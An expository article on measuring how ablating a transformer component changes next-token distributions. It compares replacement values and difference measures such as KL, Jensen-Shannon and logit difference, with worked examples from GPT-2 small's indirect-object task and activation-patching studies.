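# Measuring how ablating a component changes a language model's next-token distribution

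## Ablation and the next-token distribution

Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the vocabulary is the full list of tokens the model uses. To find out what a part of the model contributes to the distribution, researchers ablate it. They run the model normally, run it again on the same text with that part's output replaced, and compare the two distributions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares ablation to the way biologists knock out a gene to learn what it does.

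The procedure is simple, but the results are easy to misread. Researchers must decide which number should summarise the difference between two distributions over tens of thousands of tokens, and whether a score of zero means the part does nothing. A part's output also usually reaches the prediction along several routes, so they must work out what a score means when they cut only some of them. Most of the detailed evidence on these questions comes from small open models doing narrow tasks, so the answers may not carry over to the largest current systems.

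### One prompt through a transformer

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the residual stream as a communication channel. It is a running sum that later parts of the network read from and add to, and it does no processing of its own.

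In each layer, attention heads first move information between positions. For example, a head at the final "to" can read the stream at "Mary" and add something based on it to the stream at "to". An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a small network that handles one position at a time) then reads the stream and adds its own output. The heads within a layer work in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that the layer's attention output is exactly the sum of the heads' separate outputs, so it makes sense to replace one head's output and leave the others unchanged. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) counts anything that adds to the residual stream as a component, whether it is a whole attention layer, one head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

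Write $z^l$ for the stream at the last position after layer $l$, $a^l$ for the summed output of that layer's heads and $m^l$ for the output of its MLP. Then

$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l.$$

After the last layer $L$ the model rescales the stream, a step called the final normalization, and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result is one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax turns the logits $\pi$ into probabilities $p$:

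$$\pi = \mathrm{Norm}(z^L)\,W_U, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\pi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\pi_j}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) therefore subtract the average logit before measuring anything in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a 7-billion-parameter model. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If "Mary" has a logit 3.56 higher than "John", "Mary" is about 35 ($e^{3.56}$) times as probable.

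### The Mary and John task

The figure 3.56 comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, handles prompts like this. The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The right answer is the indirect object, Mary, and the wrong answer is the subject, John, whom the prompt has already mentioned twice. Across 100,000 such prompts, the average logit difference was 3.56, the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and its average probability was 49%. On average, then, about half the probability goes to other tokens, and most ways of redistributing it among them would not change the logit difference.

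Wang and colleagues traced much of the behaviour to three "name-mover" heads, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10 (counting from zero). At the last position, these heads attend mostly to the correct name and copy it towards the output. To test this copying, the team computed what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Earlier heads reduce the name movers' attention to John.

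IOI remains in use, partly because the right answer is a single token and there is an obvious wrong one to compare it with. However, accuracy on the task can be defined in different ways. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, well below 99.3%. The gap could come from different prompts or from a stricter criterion than ranking Mary above John.

### The ablation procedure

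An ablation experiment goes like this:

1. Run the model on the text and save the next-token distribution. This is the clean run.
2. Choose a component, and the token positions at which to intervene.
3. Choose a replacement value to stand in for the component's output.
4. Run the model again on the same text. When the computation reaches the component, overwrite its output with the replacement value, then let the rest of the network carry on. This is the ablated run.
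5. Compare the ablated distribution with the clean one, and average over many prompts or positions.

The model's weights stay the same during ablation. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, multiplies a component's output by 1 or 0 before it enters the residual stream.

Keeping the text the same in step 4 takes care when the model generates that text. If the ablated model generated its own text, the two runs would soon have different text, and the comparison would mix the effect of the ablation with the effect of the new wording. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) avoids this by feeding the ablated model the tokens that the intact model generated, then comparing the two distributions token by token.

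Testing every head separately takes one ablated run per head on each batch of text, so GPT-2 small needs 144 runs per batch. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits this method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 applied it to the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier Google model, and found that ablating most of them individually made little difference to performance.

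Step 3 has three common answers:

- Zero ablation replaces the component's output with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some reference text.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output the component produced on a different input.

The last name comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that tests an explanation of a network by swapping in activations that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the explanation is correct. Li and Janson (2024) propose a fourth option in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, which is to search for the constant that harms the model's performance least and use it as the replacement.

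The choice matters because these replacements remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Wang and colleagues worried that later parts of GPT-2 small might depend on the average as a fixed offset, so zeroing a head would disrupt computation unrelated to the information the head carries. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice and used mean ablation instead.

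Mean ablation doesn't remove information that is constant across the reference text. One name appears twice in every IOI prompt, so an average over IOI prompts would still encode that a name repeats, which helps in solving the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. The replacement deletes information that later components needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It can also add misleading information. For example, resampling from a prompt about Alice and Bob may insert information about Alice, and the later layers then process a mixture of two prompts that may never have occurred in training. An ablation score alone doesn't separate the two kinds of damage.

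### Total, direct and indirect effect

The residual stream at the last position runs from the embedding to the logits. Component A writes to it early, and component B later reads from it and writes back to it. A's output can reach the logits directly through the stream or by passing through B.

The total effect of ablating A is the change in the model's output when the replacement value takes the place of A's output and B computes its own output from that value. The five-step procedure measures this effect. The direct effect is the change when the replacement reaches only the final residual stream and B still receives A's clean-run output. The indirect effect is the change when B receives the replacement but A's own contribution to the final residual stream stays as it was in the clean run.

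Ignoring normalization, suppose A adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", and B adds 1 when A's output is in the residual stream. Zeroing A then has a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of −1, for a total effect of −3. Suppose instead B adds nothing when A's output is present and 2 when it is missing. The direct effect is still −2, but the indirect effect is +2, so the total effect is 0.

Something close to the second case happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The total effect of an ablation can therefore be small even when its direct effect is large.

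The direct and indirect changes add up exactly to the total change in the final residual stream, because the stream is a sum. They may not add up after the normalization and the softmax. McGrath and colleagues handle the normalization by fixing its scaling factor at its clean value, which makes each logit a sum of contributions from the components. Direct effects then take little compute to calculate. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a method that subtracts the head's output from the stream at the end of the model and adds the replacement, without rerunning any later layers.

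Only components at the last position can directly affect the prediction made there. A head's output at "Mary" must pass through at least one later attention head to reach "to", so its effect is entirely indirect. If no later component depends on a head's output, the head's direct and total effects are equal.

An ablation can also remove only some of a head's effects. Olsson and colleagues compare two ways of zeroing a head. In the "full" version, the change affects every later calculation. In the "pattern-preserving" version, they first record where every head attends in the clean run, then force the same attention patterns on the ablated run. This removes the ablated head's effect on what later heads copy but keeps its effect on where they attend.

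Path-based ablation extends this idea to arbitrary connections by replacing a component's output only along chosen routes. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, interventions on single paths can distinguish two cases that look the same under ordinary component-by-component interventions. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B takes A's output as input and boosts or cancels the signal.

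### Four inputs to one score

An ablation score therefore depends on the text, the replacement value and the measure used to compare the two runs, as well as on the component or path ablated. Changing any one of these can change the score, sometimes by a lot.

The measured effect of an ablation can depend heavily on the text used to test it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed the five attention heads in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B that it had ranked highest for GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The GSM8K score fell by 40.6 points and an arithmetic score by 60.2, but the drop on general tests was only 1.0. Someone who ran only the general tests would have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

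Mean-ablating the same five heads, instead of zeroing them, lowers performance on GSM8K by 36.3 points. This figure and the zero-ablation figure each vary by about six points between random subsets of the data, so there is no clear difference between them. The replacement value makes a much bigger difference on IOI. Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers one at a time and measured how far each ablated model's predictions shifted from the original ones. For the median component, the shift with the least damaging constant was 11.1% of the shift with zeros, 17.7% of the shift with resampling and 33.0% of the shift with the mean. How much the replacement matters seems to depend on the case, so it is worth trying more than one.

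Measuring the effect along a different path can also change the result, though sometimes only slightly. *Successor Heads* studied heads that continue ordered sequences, such as Monday to Tuesday, and measured how much of their reduction in the model's loss came from continuing sequences. With resample ablation, the share was 33% for the direct effect and 30% for the total effect. With mean ablation, it was 27% for the total effect. The conclusion holds for all three measurements, which is stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

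The remaining choice is how to measure the change. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) scores its head ablations by the rise in loss over 10,000 web documents. The loss at each position depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core* uses the KL divergence, which depends on the whole distribution. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) saves several quantities from each ablated run, including the correct token's logit and probability, the model's top choice, and the KL divergence from the clean distribution. These measures can disagree. If an ablation lowers the probability of "Mary" from 90% to 60% but "Mary" is still the top choice, the number of correct answers doesn't change, even though the KL divergence is clearly above zero.

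## The measures of difference and what each responds to

Each common measure turns the clean and ablated distributions at a position into a single number. The measures differ in which changes raise, lower or don't affect that number.

A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show this. Suppose the prompt is the one about Mary and John, and the two runs give these invented probabilities:

| | Mary | John | the | her |
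|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, $p$ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Ablated run, $q$ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The ablation moved ten percentage points of probability from "Mary" to "John". All logarithms below are natural, so divergences are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

### Comparing whole distributions

The KL divergence from the clean run to the ablated run is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

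KL divergence takes the logarithm of each token's ratio of clean to ablated probability, then averages these logarithms, weighted by clean probability. "Mary" contributes 0.1079, "John" contributes −0.0811 and the other two tokens contribute nothing, so the total is 0.0268 nats. Individual terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

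Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives the reverse KL divergence, which is 0.0291 here. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core* averages under the clean distribution, while *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages under the changed model. Its method adds vectors to a model's last hidden state to steer its responses, and uses the KL divergence to limit the side effects. Both directions can be called "KL divergence", so it is worth checking the formula.

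The two directions give similar values in this example, but they can differ much more. Suppose the clean run gives a token a probability of 0.0001, the ablated run gives it 0.05, and one other token takes the rest. The forward KL is 0.051 and the reverse KL is 0.262. The first token has a large log-ratio, but the forward KL gives it almost no weight because it weights each token by its probability in the clean run. If the ablation instead lowers the token from 0.05 to 0.0001, the two values swap. The forward direction is therefore more sensitive to tokens that an ablation removes, and the reverse direction to tokens that it introduces.

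The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

Here $m$ is (0.65, 0.25, 0.09, 0.01), the two KL terms are 0.0072 and 0.0067, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0070. Swapping the runs does not change the value, which cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.693. If we pick one of the two runs with a fair coin flip and draw a token from its distribution, the divergence is the average amount of information the token alone gives about which run we picked. In this example, that is about 1% of the information needed to identify the run with certainty.

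In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for preferring the Jensen-Shannon divergence to the KL divergence. They remove parts of the prompt, such as the system instructions, and leave the network intact. They argue that neither distribution in such a comparison is a natural reference, so the measure should be symmetric. They also want a bounded measure, because the KL divergence is infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to a token that the first allows. Finally, they note that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is related to how well the best possible classifier could tell the two distributions apart.

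The first two reasons are weaker when a component is removed. The clean run is then an obvious reference, since it is the model under study. And as *VERPO* (2026) notes, a softmax over finite logits gives every token a positive probability in exact arithmetic, so an infinite KL divergence comes from rounding.

Total variation distance is the simplest of these measures:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|.$$

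Total variation is 0.10 here, the amount of probability that moved. It is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1. In the coin game, the best possible guesser identifies which distribution a token came from with probability $\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$, or 55% of the time. If every token has a score between 0 and 1, the ablation cannot change the average score by more than the total variation, 0.10. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove a general version of this bound for any bounded reward.

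Pinsker's inequality connects total variation to the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.116, or 0.121 with the reverse KL, and both are above the total variation of 0.10. The inequality means that a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation.

A small total variation doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence, and the two measures can rank ablations differently. Suppose a different ablation lowers "her" from 0.01 to one in a million and raises "Mary" by the same amount. The total variation is 0.01, a tenth of its value in the main example, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0035, half its earlier value, but the KL divergence is 0.082, three times its earlier value. If "her" fell to one in a trillion, the KL divergence would be 0.22 and the total variation would still be 0.01.

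### Comparing chosen tokens

Often the researcher cares about only one answer. The obvious measure is then the change in that answer's probability, which is −0.10 for "Mary", or the change in its log-probability, which is $\ln(0.60/0.70)=-0.154$.

Heimersheim and Nanda object to raw probabilities because the same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the answer's logit might raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Log-probabilities are better in this respect, but they level off once the answer is the model's top choice, so further increases in its logit barely change them. Neither measure responds to changes among the other tokens. If an ablation lowered "John" from 0.20 to 0.01 and raised "her" from 0.01 to 0.20, the answer, "Mary", would stay at 0.70 and neither measure would change, but the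 KL divergence would be 0.57 nats.

The change in cross-entropy loss is closely related. The loss at a position is minus the log-probability of the token $y$ that actually came next in the text, so the ablation changes it by

$$\Delta\text{loss}=\ln p_y-\ln q_y .$$

The change in loss is +0.154 if the text continued with "Mary", −0.405 if it continued with "John", and zero if it continued with either of the other tokens. A positive value means the ablated model predicted the text worse. The loss needs no hand-picked answer, so it works on ordinary documents.

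The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it falls from $\ln 3.5=1.253$ to $\ln 2=0.693$, a change of −0.560. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most when measures disagree. Apart from the effect of the final normalization, each component's addition to the residual stream changes the logit difference by a fixed amount, whatever the starting probability. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, which is useful if the question is how the model chooses between them.

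Because of that cancellation, the logit difference can miss changes in the probabilities of other tokens. If the ablated run gave (0.35, 0.10, 0.54, 0.01), "Mary" would still be 3.5 times as likely as "John", so the logit difference would not have moved, but "the" would be the top prediction and the KL divergence would be 0.46 nats. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a logit difference can improve because the wrong answer's logit fell. If a run initially favours the wrong answer, any damage that pushes the model towards uniform guessing will look like an improvement. They recommend checking the two logits or log-probabilities separately.

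Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, use a variant that compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit among the other tokens, so they don't have to choose a wrong answer in advance. Their experiments copy attention-head outputs from a run with worked reasoning into a run without it, in a model with half a billion parameters solving school maths problems. They report the share of the gap in this margin that the copying closes, which tracks the preference for the right answer, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the reasoning run, which tracks the whole distribution.

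Top-1 agreement is cruder. It records whether the two runs have the same most likely token, and averaging it over many positions gives the percentage where they do. In the example, the most likely token is the same in both runs, so the measure shows no change.

The top token changes more easily when the top two logits are close to begin with. Wu and Xu prove that it cannot change if the clean gap between those two logits is larger than the spread of the logit changes, meaning the largest change minus the smallest. In the example the gap is 1.25 and the spread is 0.56, so the top token cannot change. Their experiments ran the same 7-billion-parameter model with different software and number formats, so the differences came from arithmetic and not from ablation, but the same reasoning applies to ablation. In the five setups that stayed closest to the 32-bit reference, the top token changed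 only among the 39 of 500 prompts where the top two logits were within 0.25 of each other. An ablation's top-1 agreement could therefore be low or high because of how close the top two logits were on the prompts tested.

The table gives the properties of each measure, with differences taken as ablated minus clean.

| Measure | Range | If the runs swap places | Value in the example | Changes it misses or understates |
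|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, clean to ablated | 0 upwards, no limit | Value changes | 0.0268 | Rises in tokens the clean run made very unlikely |
| KL, ablated to clean | 0 upwards, no limit | Value changes | 0.0291 | Falls in tokens the ablated run makes very unlikely |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 to 0.693 | Same value | 0.0070 | How rare a rare token has become; further change once the distributions barely overlap |
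| Total variation | 0 to 1 | Same value | 0.10 | Large relative changes in rare tokens |
| Loss | Any number | Sign flips | +0.154 after "Mary", −0.405 after "John" | Shifts among tokens that did not come next |
| Answer's probability | −1 to 1 | Sign flips | −0.10 | Shifts among other tokens; logit changes when the answer is near 0 or 1 |
| Answer's log-probability | Any number | Sign flips | −0.154 | Shifts among other tokens; logit changes when the answer is near 1 |
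| Logit difference | Any number | Sign flips | −0.560 | Anything that moves both logits equally |
| Top-1 agreement | 0 or 1 at each position | Same value | 1 | Any change that leaves the top token in place |

### How the KL divergence relates to the loss

The KL divergence and the change in loss both use the log-ratio $\ln(p_i/q_i)$. They differ in how they weight it. Let $r$ be the true distribution, that is, how often each token really follows this text. Averaging the change in loss over $r$ gives

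$$\mathbb{E}_r[\Delta\text{loss}]=\sum_i r_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}=\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p).$$

If the clean model is perfectly calibrated to the text, so that $r=p$, the expected rise in loss is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training*, explains the KL divergence as the extra loss from predicting with $q$ when the truth is $p$. For any other $r$, the expected rise in loss differs from the KL divergence by $\sum_i (r_i-p_i)\ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero only by coincidence.

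Three possible truths show how much this matters:

- If the clean run is right, the ablation raises the expected loss by 0.0268.
- If the ablated run is right, the ablation lowers the expected loss by 0.0291, which is the reverse KL divergence.
- If the truth is about (0.652, 0.248, 0.09, 0.01), the expected loss doesn't change.

The KL divergence from the clean distribution to the ablated distribution is 0.0268 in all three cases. It measures how much the component changes the output, and the loss measures whether the change helps.

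Some components make predictions worse. *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses the term "negative heads" for attention heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that when researchers ablate many components at once, the improvement in score from removing a harmful head can hide the damage from removing a useful one, so half of a circuit may appear to perform the whole task. The KL divergence instead counts any departure from the clean output against the ablated model, so, as Li and Janson note, no ablated model can beat the original on this measure. However, Heimersheim and Nanda say that it also picks up variation the researcher may not care about.

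The KL divergence needs less data, another advantage that Li and Janson mention. At the example position, the loss changes by +0.154, −0.405 or zero, depending on which token comes next. If the clean run's probabilities are correct, the average change is 0.0268, but the standard deviation is 0.221, about eight times larger. Estimating that average to within 10% (one standard error) would take about 6,800 positions like this one. The KL divergence gives the same number from a single position because it averages over the whole vocabulary instead of over the tokens that occur in the data.

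The KL divergence is the better measure of what a component does to the output, while the loss is the better measure of whether the model needs that component to predict text well. Reporting both takes little extra compute, since both can be calculated from the same two runs.

### Small changes in the logits

When an ablation changes the logits only slightly, the KL divergence has a simple approximate form. *JuDi* (2026) gives a short derivation. Write $z$ for the clean logits, $\delta z$ for the change in them, and $A(z)=\ln\sum_i e^{z_i}$. Then $\ln p_i=z_i-A(z)$, and substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives the exact expression

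$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=A(z+\delta z)-A(z)-p^{\top}\delta z .$$

The first derivative of $A$ is $p$, and its matrix of second derivatives is $F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Expanding $A(z+\delta z)$ to second order produces a term $p^{\top}\delta z$, which cancels the last term above and leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta z^{\top}F\,\delta z .$$

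The first-order term had to cancel, because the KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed. Multiplying out the matrix gives a more intuitive version, which Entesari and colleagues also use:

$$\tfrac12\,\delta z^{\top}F\,\delta z=\tfrac12\Big[\sum_i p_i\,\delta z_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_i\,\delta z_i\Big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta z).$$

The KL divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its clean probability. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit does not change this variance, so it contributes nothing. This holds for any size of $c$, because the addition multiplies every $e^{z_i}$ by $e^c$, and the softmax divides that factor out. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) proves the matrix version, $F\mathbf{1}=0$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. A single raw logit is therefore an unreliable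 measure, because part of its change may be a shift common to all tokens, which has no effect on any probability.

In the running example, one can take the logit changes to be $\ln(q_i/p_i)$, or (−0.154, +0.405, 0, 0). Their variance is 0.0488, so the approximation gives 0.0244, which is 9% below the true 0.0268. If every logit change were half as large, the KL divergence would be 0.0064 and the approximation 0.0061, which is 5% too low. Halving the changes thus cuts the KL divergence to roughly a quarter, but total variation only to about half. If one component's logit effects are a tenth as large as another's, with the same pattern across tokens, its KL divergence will be about a hundredth as large.

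Wu and Xu's proof contains an exact formula that accounts for the error. Let $p_t$ be the distribution after a fraction $t$ of the logit change. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int_0^1(1-t)\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(\delta z)\,dt .$$

If the variance were constant along the path, the integral would be exactly half the variance. Here the variance grows from 0.049 at the clean end to 0.063 at the ablated end, so the approximation is too low. The reverse KL is larger than the forward KL in this example because its weight is $t$ instead of $1-t$, which favours the ablated end. For small enough changes the two directions agree, as *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) also notes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then about a quarter of either one, because each distribution is half as far from their average as from the other distribution.

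The weighting by $p$ also makes the same logit change count for much less when the model is confident. Lowering the top token's logit by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.12 nats if that token had a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0007 nats, about 170 times less, if it had a probability of 0.999. A component can therefore change the logits a lot and still have a tiny KL divergence if the researcher tests it only where the model is confident.

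The approximation extends back into the network. Suppose an intervention adds a small vector $\alpha v$ to a hidden state, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ a size. The logits change by about $\alpha Jv$, where the Jacobian $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to that state. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) substitutes this into the formula to get

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,v^{\top}J^{\top}FJ\,v .$$

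*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that the curvature of the network itself adds no further second-order term, again because the KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed.

The quadratic approximation is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a component's whole output can be a large one. Entesari and colleagues point out that the approximation can be above or below the true KL divergence, so it doesn't give a bound in either direction. It is useful for understanding what the measure responds to, but an actual ablation score should come from running the ablated model.

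### Averaging over positions and texts

A score for a component nearly always averages over many positions. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core*, the January 2026 study of attention heads that carry information jointly, both models read the intact model's response. For a response of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q_t(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big),$$

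where $x_{<t}$ stands for the prompt and the tokens the intact model has written so far.

The chain rule for the KL divergence shows why both models should get the same tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the response is the sum of the log-ratios at each step. Averaging over responses written by the clean model gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q_t(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

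where $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' distributions over whole responses. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states the same identity for language models in general. In every term both models read the same earlier tokens, and the clean model wrote them, so the identity does not cover a comparison in which each model reads its own text. The study's average is therefore an estimate of the divergence between whole responses, divided by their length, provided the clean model samples its tokens from its own probabilities. If it always picks the top token, the average describes that one response.

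Small differences per token can add up. If every position in a 100-token response had the example's KL divergence of 0.0268, the divergence for the whole response would be 2.68 nats. A typical response from the clean model would then be about 15 times less probable under the ablated model.

An average can also hide where the change happened, and with a signed measure such as the loss, gains and losses cancel. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) removed a 20-dimensional subspace that carries position information from the outputs of a group of attention heads. The loss rose by 0.0117 nats on average, compared with 0.0011 for a random subspace of the same size. When the model had to predict a token inside a number, the loss rose by 0.028. It rose by 0.016 for tokens that begin a word and 0.002 for punctuation, but fell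 by 0.006 for tokens that continue a word.

KL divergences can't cancel in this way because they are never negative, but their average can still hide how the change is distributed. A mean of 0.0268 nats could come from a slight change everywhere or from a change of 2.68 nats at one position in a hundred. Percentiles, or a breakdown by token type, would distinguish the two cases. In Wu and Xu's comparison of number formats, breaking the results down by the gap between the top two logits revealed a large difference. In three setups with the less precise 16-bit format, between 9% and 11% of all prompts exceeded their limit on the average size of the log-ratio, compared with 27% to 34% of the 62 prompts where the top two logits were within half a unit of each other.

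The divergence also has to be computed on each prompt before averaging across prompts, because averaging the probabilities first can cancel opposite changes. Suppose an ablation moves ten percentage points from "Mary" to "John" on one prompt, as in the example, and does exactly the reverse on a second prompt, turning $q$ into $p$. Averaging the probabilities first gives (0.65, 0.25, 0.09, 0.01) for both the original and ablated runs, so the divergence is zero. Computing the divergence on each prompt and then averaging gives 0.0280.

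## Experiments that change the measure or the replacement value

The invented examples show that two measures can rank ablations differently, but not how often this happens in a real network. Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic attempt to find out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They kept the model and task fixed, varied the measure and the way they disturbed the prompt, and checked whether the same components still looked important.

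### Three measures and two ways to corrupt a prompt

Their technique, activation patching, works in the opposite direction from ablation. An ablation takes a normal run and removes something from it, while Zhang and Nanda took a damaged run and put something back:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and save each component's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which lacks information needed for the right answer.
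3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but give one component the output it had in the clean run.

If the third run recovers some of the clean behaviour, that component probably carries information the answer depends on.

The experiment on the Mary and John task used GPT-2 small and 500 prompts, and corrupted only the second "John", using two methods. Symmetric token replacement changes it to "Mary", which gives an ordinary sentence whose right answer is "John". Gaussian noise keeps the word but adds random noise to its embedding, scaled to three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings.

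They scored every attention head in three ways: the rise in the correct name's probability, the rise in the logit difference, and the fall in KL divergence from the clean distribution. They rescaled the logit difference so that 0 meant no better than the corrupted run and 1 meant fully restored. A head counted as detected if its score was at least two standard deviations from the mean score across heads.

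Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit by function, so the results could be checked against their classification. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads register that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce the name movers' attention to John. Two negative name movers, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero) and L11H10, lower the correct name's logit. The table shows how many heads of each type each combination detected.

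| Corruption | Measure | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate-token (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Induction (of 2) | Negative name movers (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
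| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The measures differed on only one head with token replacement, but on several with noise. Under noise, probability and KL divergence gave L0H10 a significant negative score, which would mean that the head hurts performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. No combination of measure and replacement value came close to recovering the whole circuit, and all of them missed at least two of the three name movers.

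Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network in a state unlike any it was in during training. In clean runs, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the right name. Under noise, they give 26% to the right name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean outputs brings the rescaled logit difference to 1.04 after token replacement, which is full recovery, but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but the same concern applies to any ablation that inserts unusual values.

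### Why probability can miss a harmful head

Measuring probability failed to detect L11H10 because a probability can't fall below zero. After token replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The average head scored 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the cutoff for a negative detection at −0.027. To reach that cutoff, a head had to push the right name's probability almost to zero, and L11H10 scored only −0.022.

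To test this explanation, they replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. The probability of the original correct name then fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither negative head. The logit difference still detected both because it has no lower bound.

Because probability can't exceed 1, it can understate the effect of ablating a harmful head. The clean model gives the right name a probability of about 0.48 on these prompts, so removing a harmful head can raise it substantially. On a prompt where that probability is already 0.99, removing a harmful head can add at most one percentage point, however large the head's effect on the logits.

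### Other prompts and other tasks

The choice of which words to corrupt affected the results more than the choice of measure did. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" but left the second "John" alone, five of the six combinations detected all three name movers, and none detected an S-inhibition head. Only the logit difference detected the negative name movers this time, and the KL divergence missed both. The results probably changed because each corruption removes different information, and restoring a head can only show its role in handling the information that was removed.

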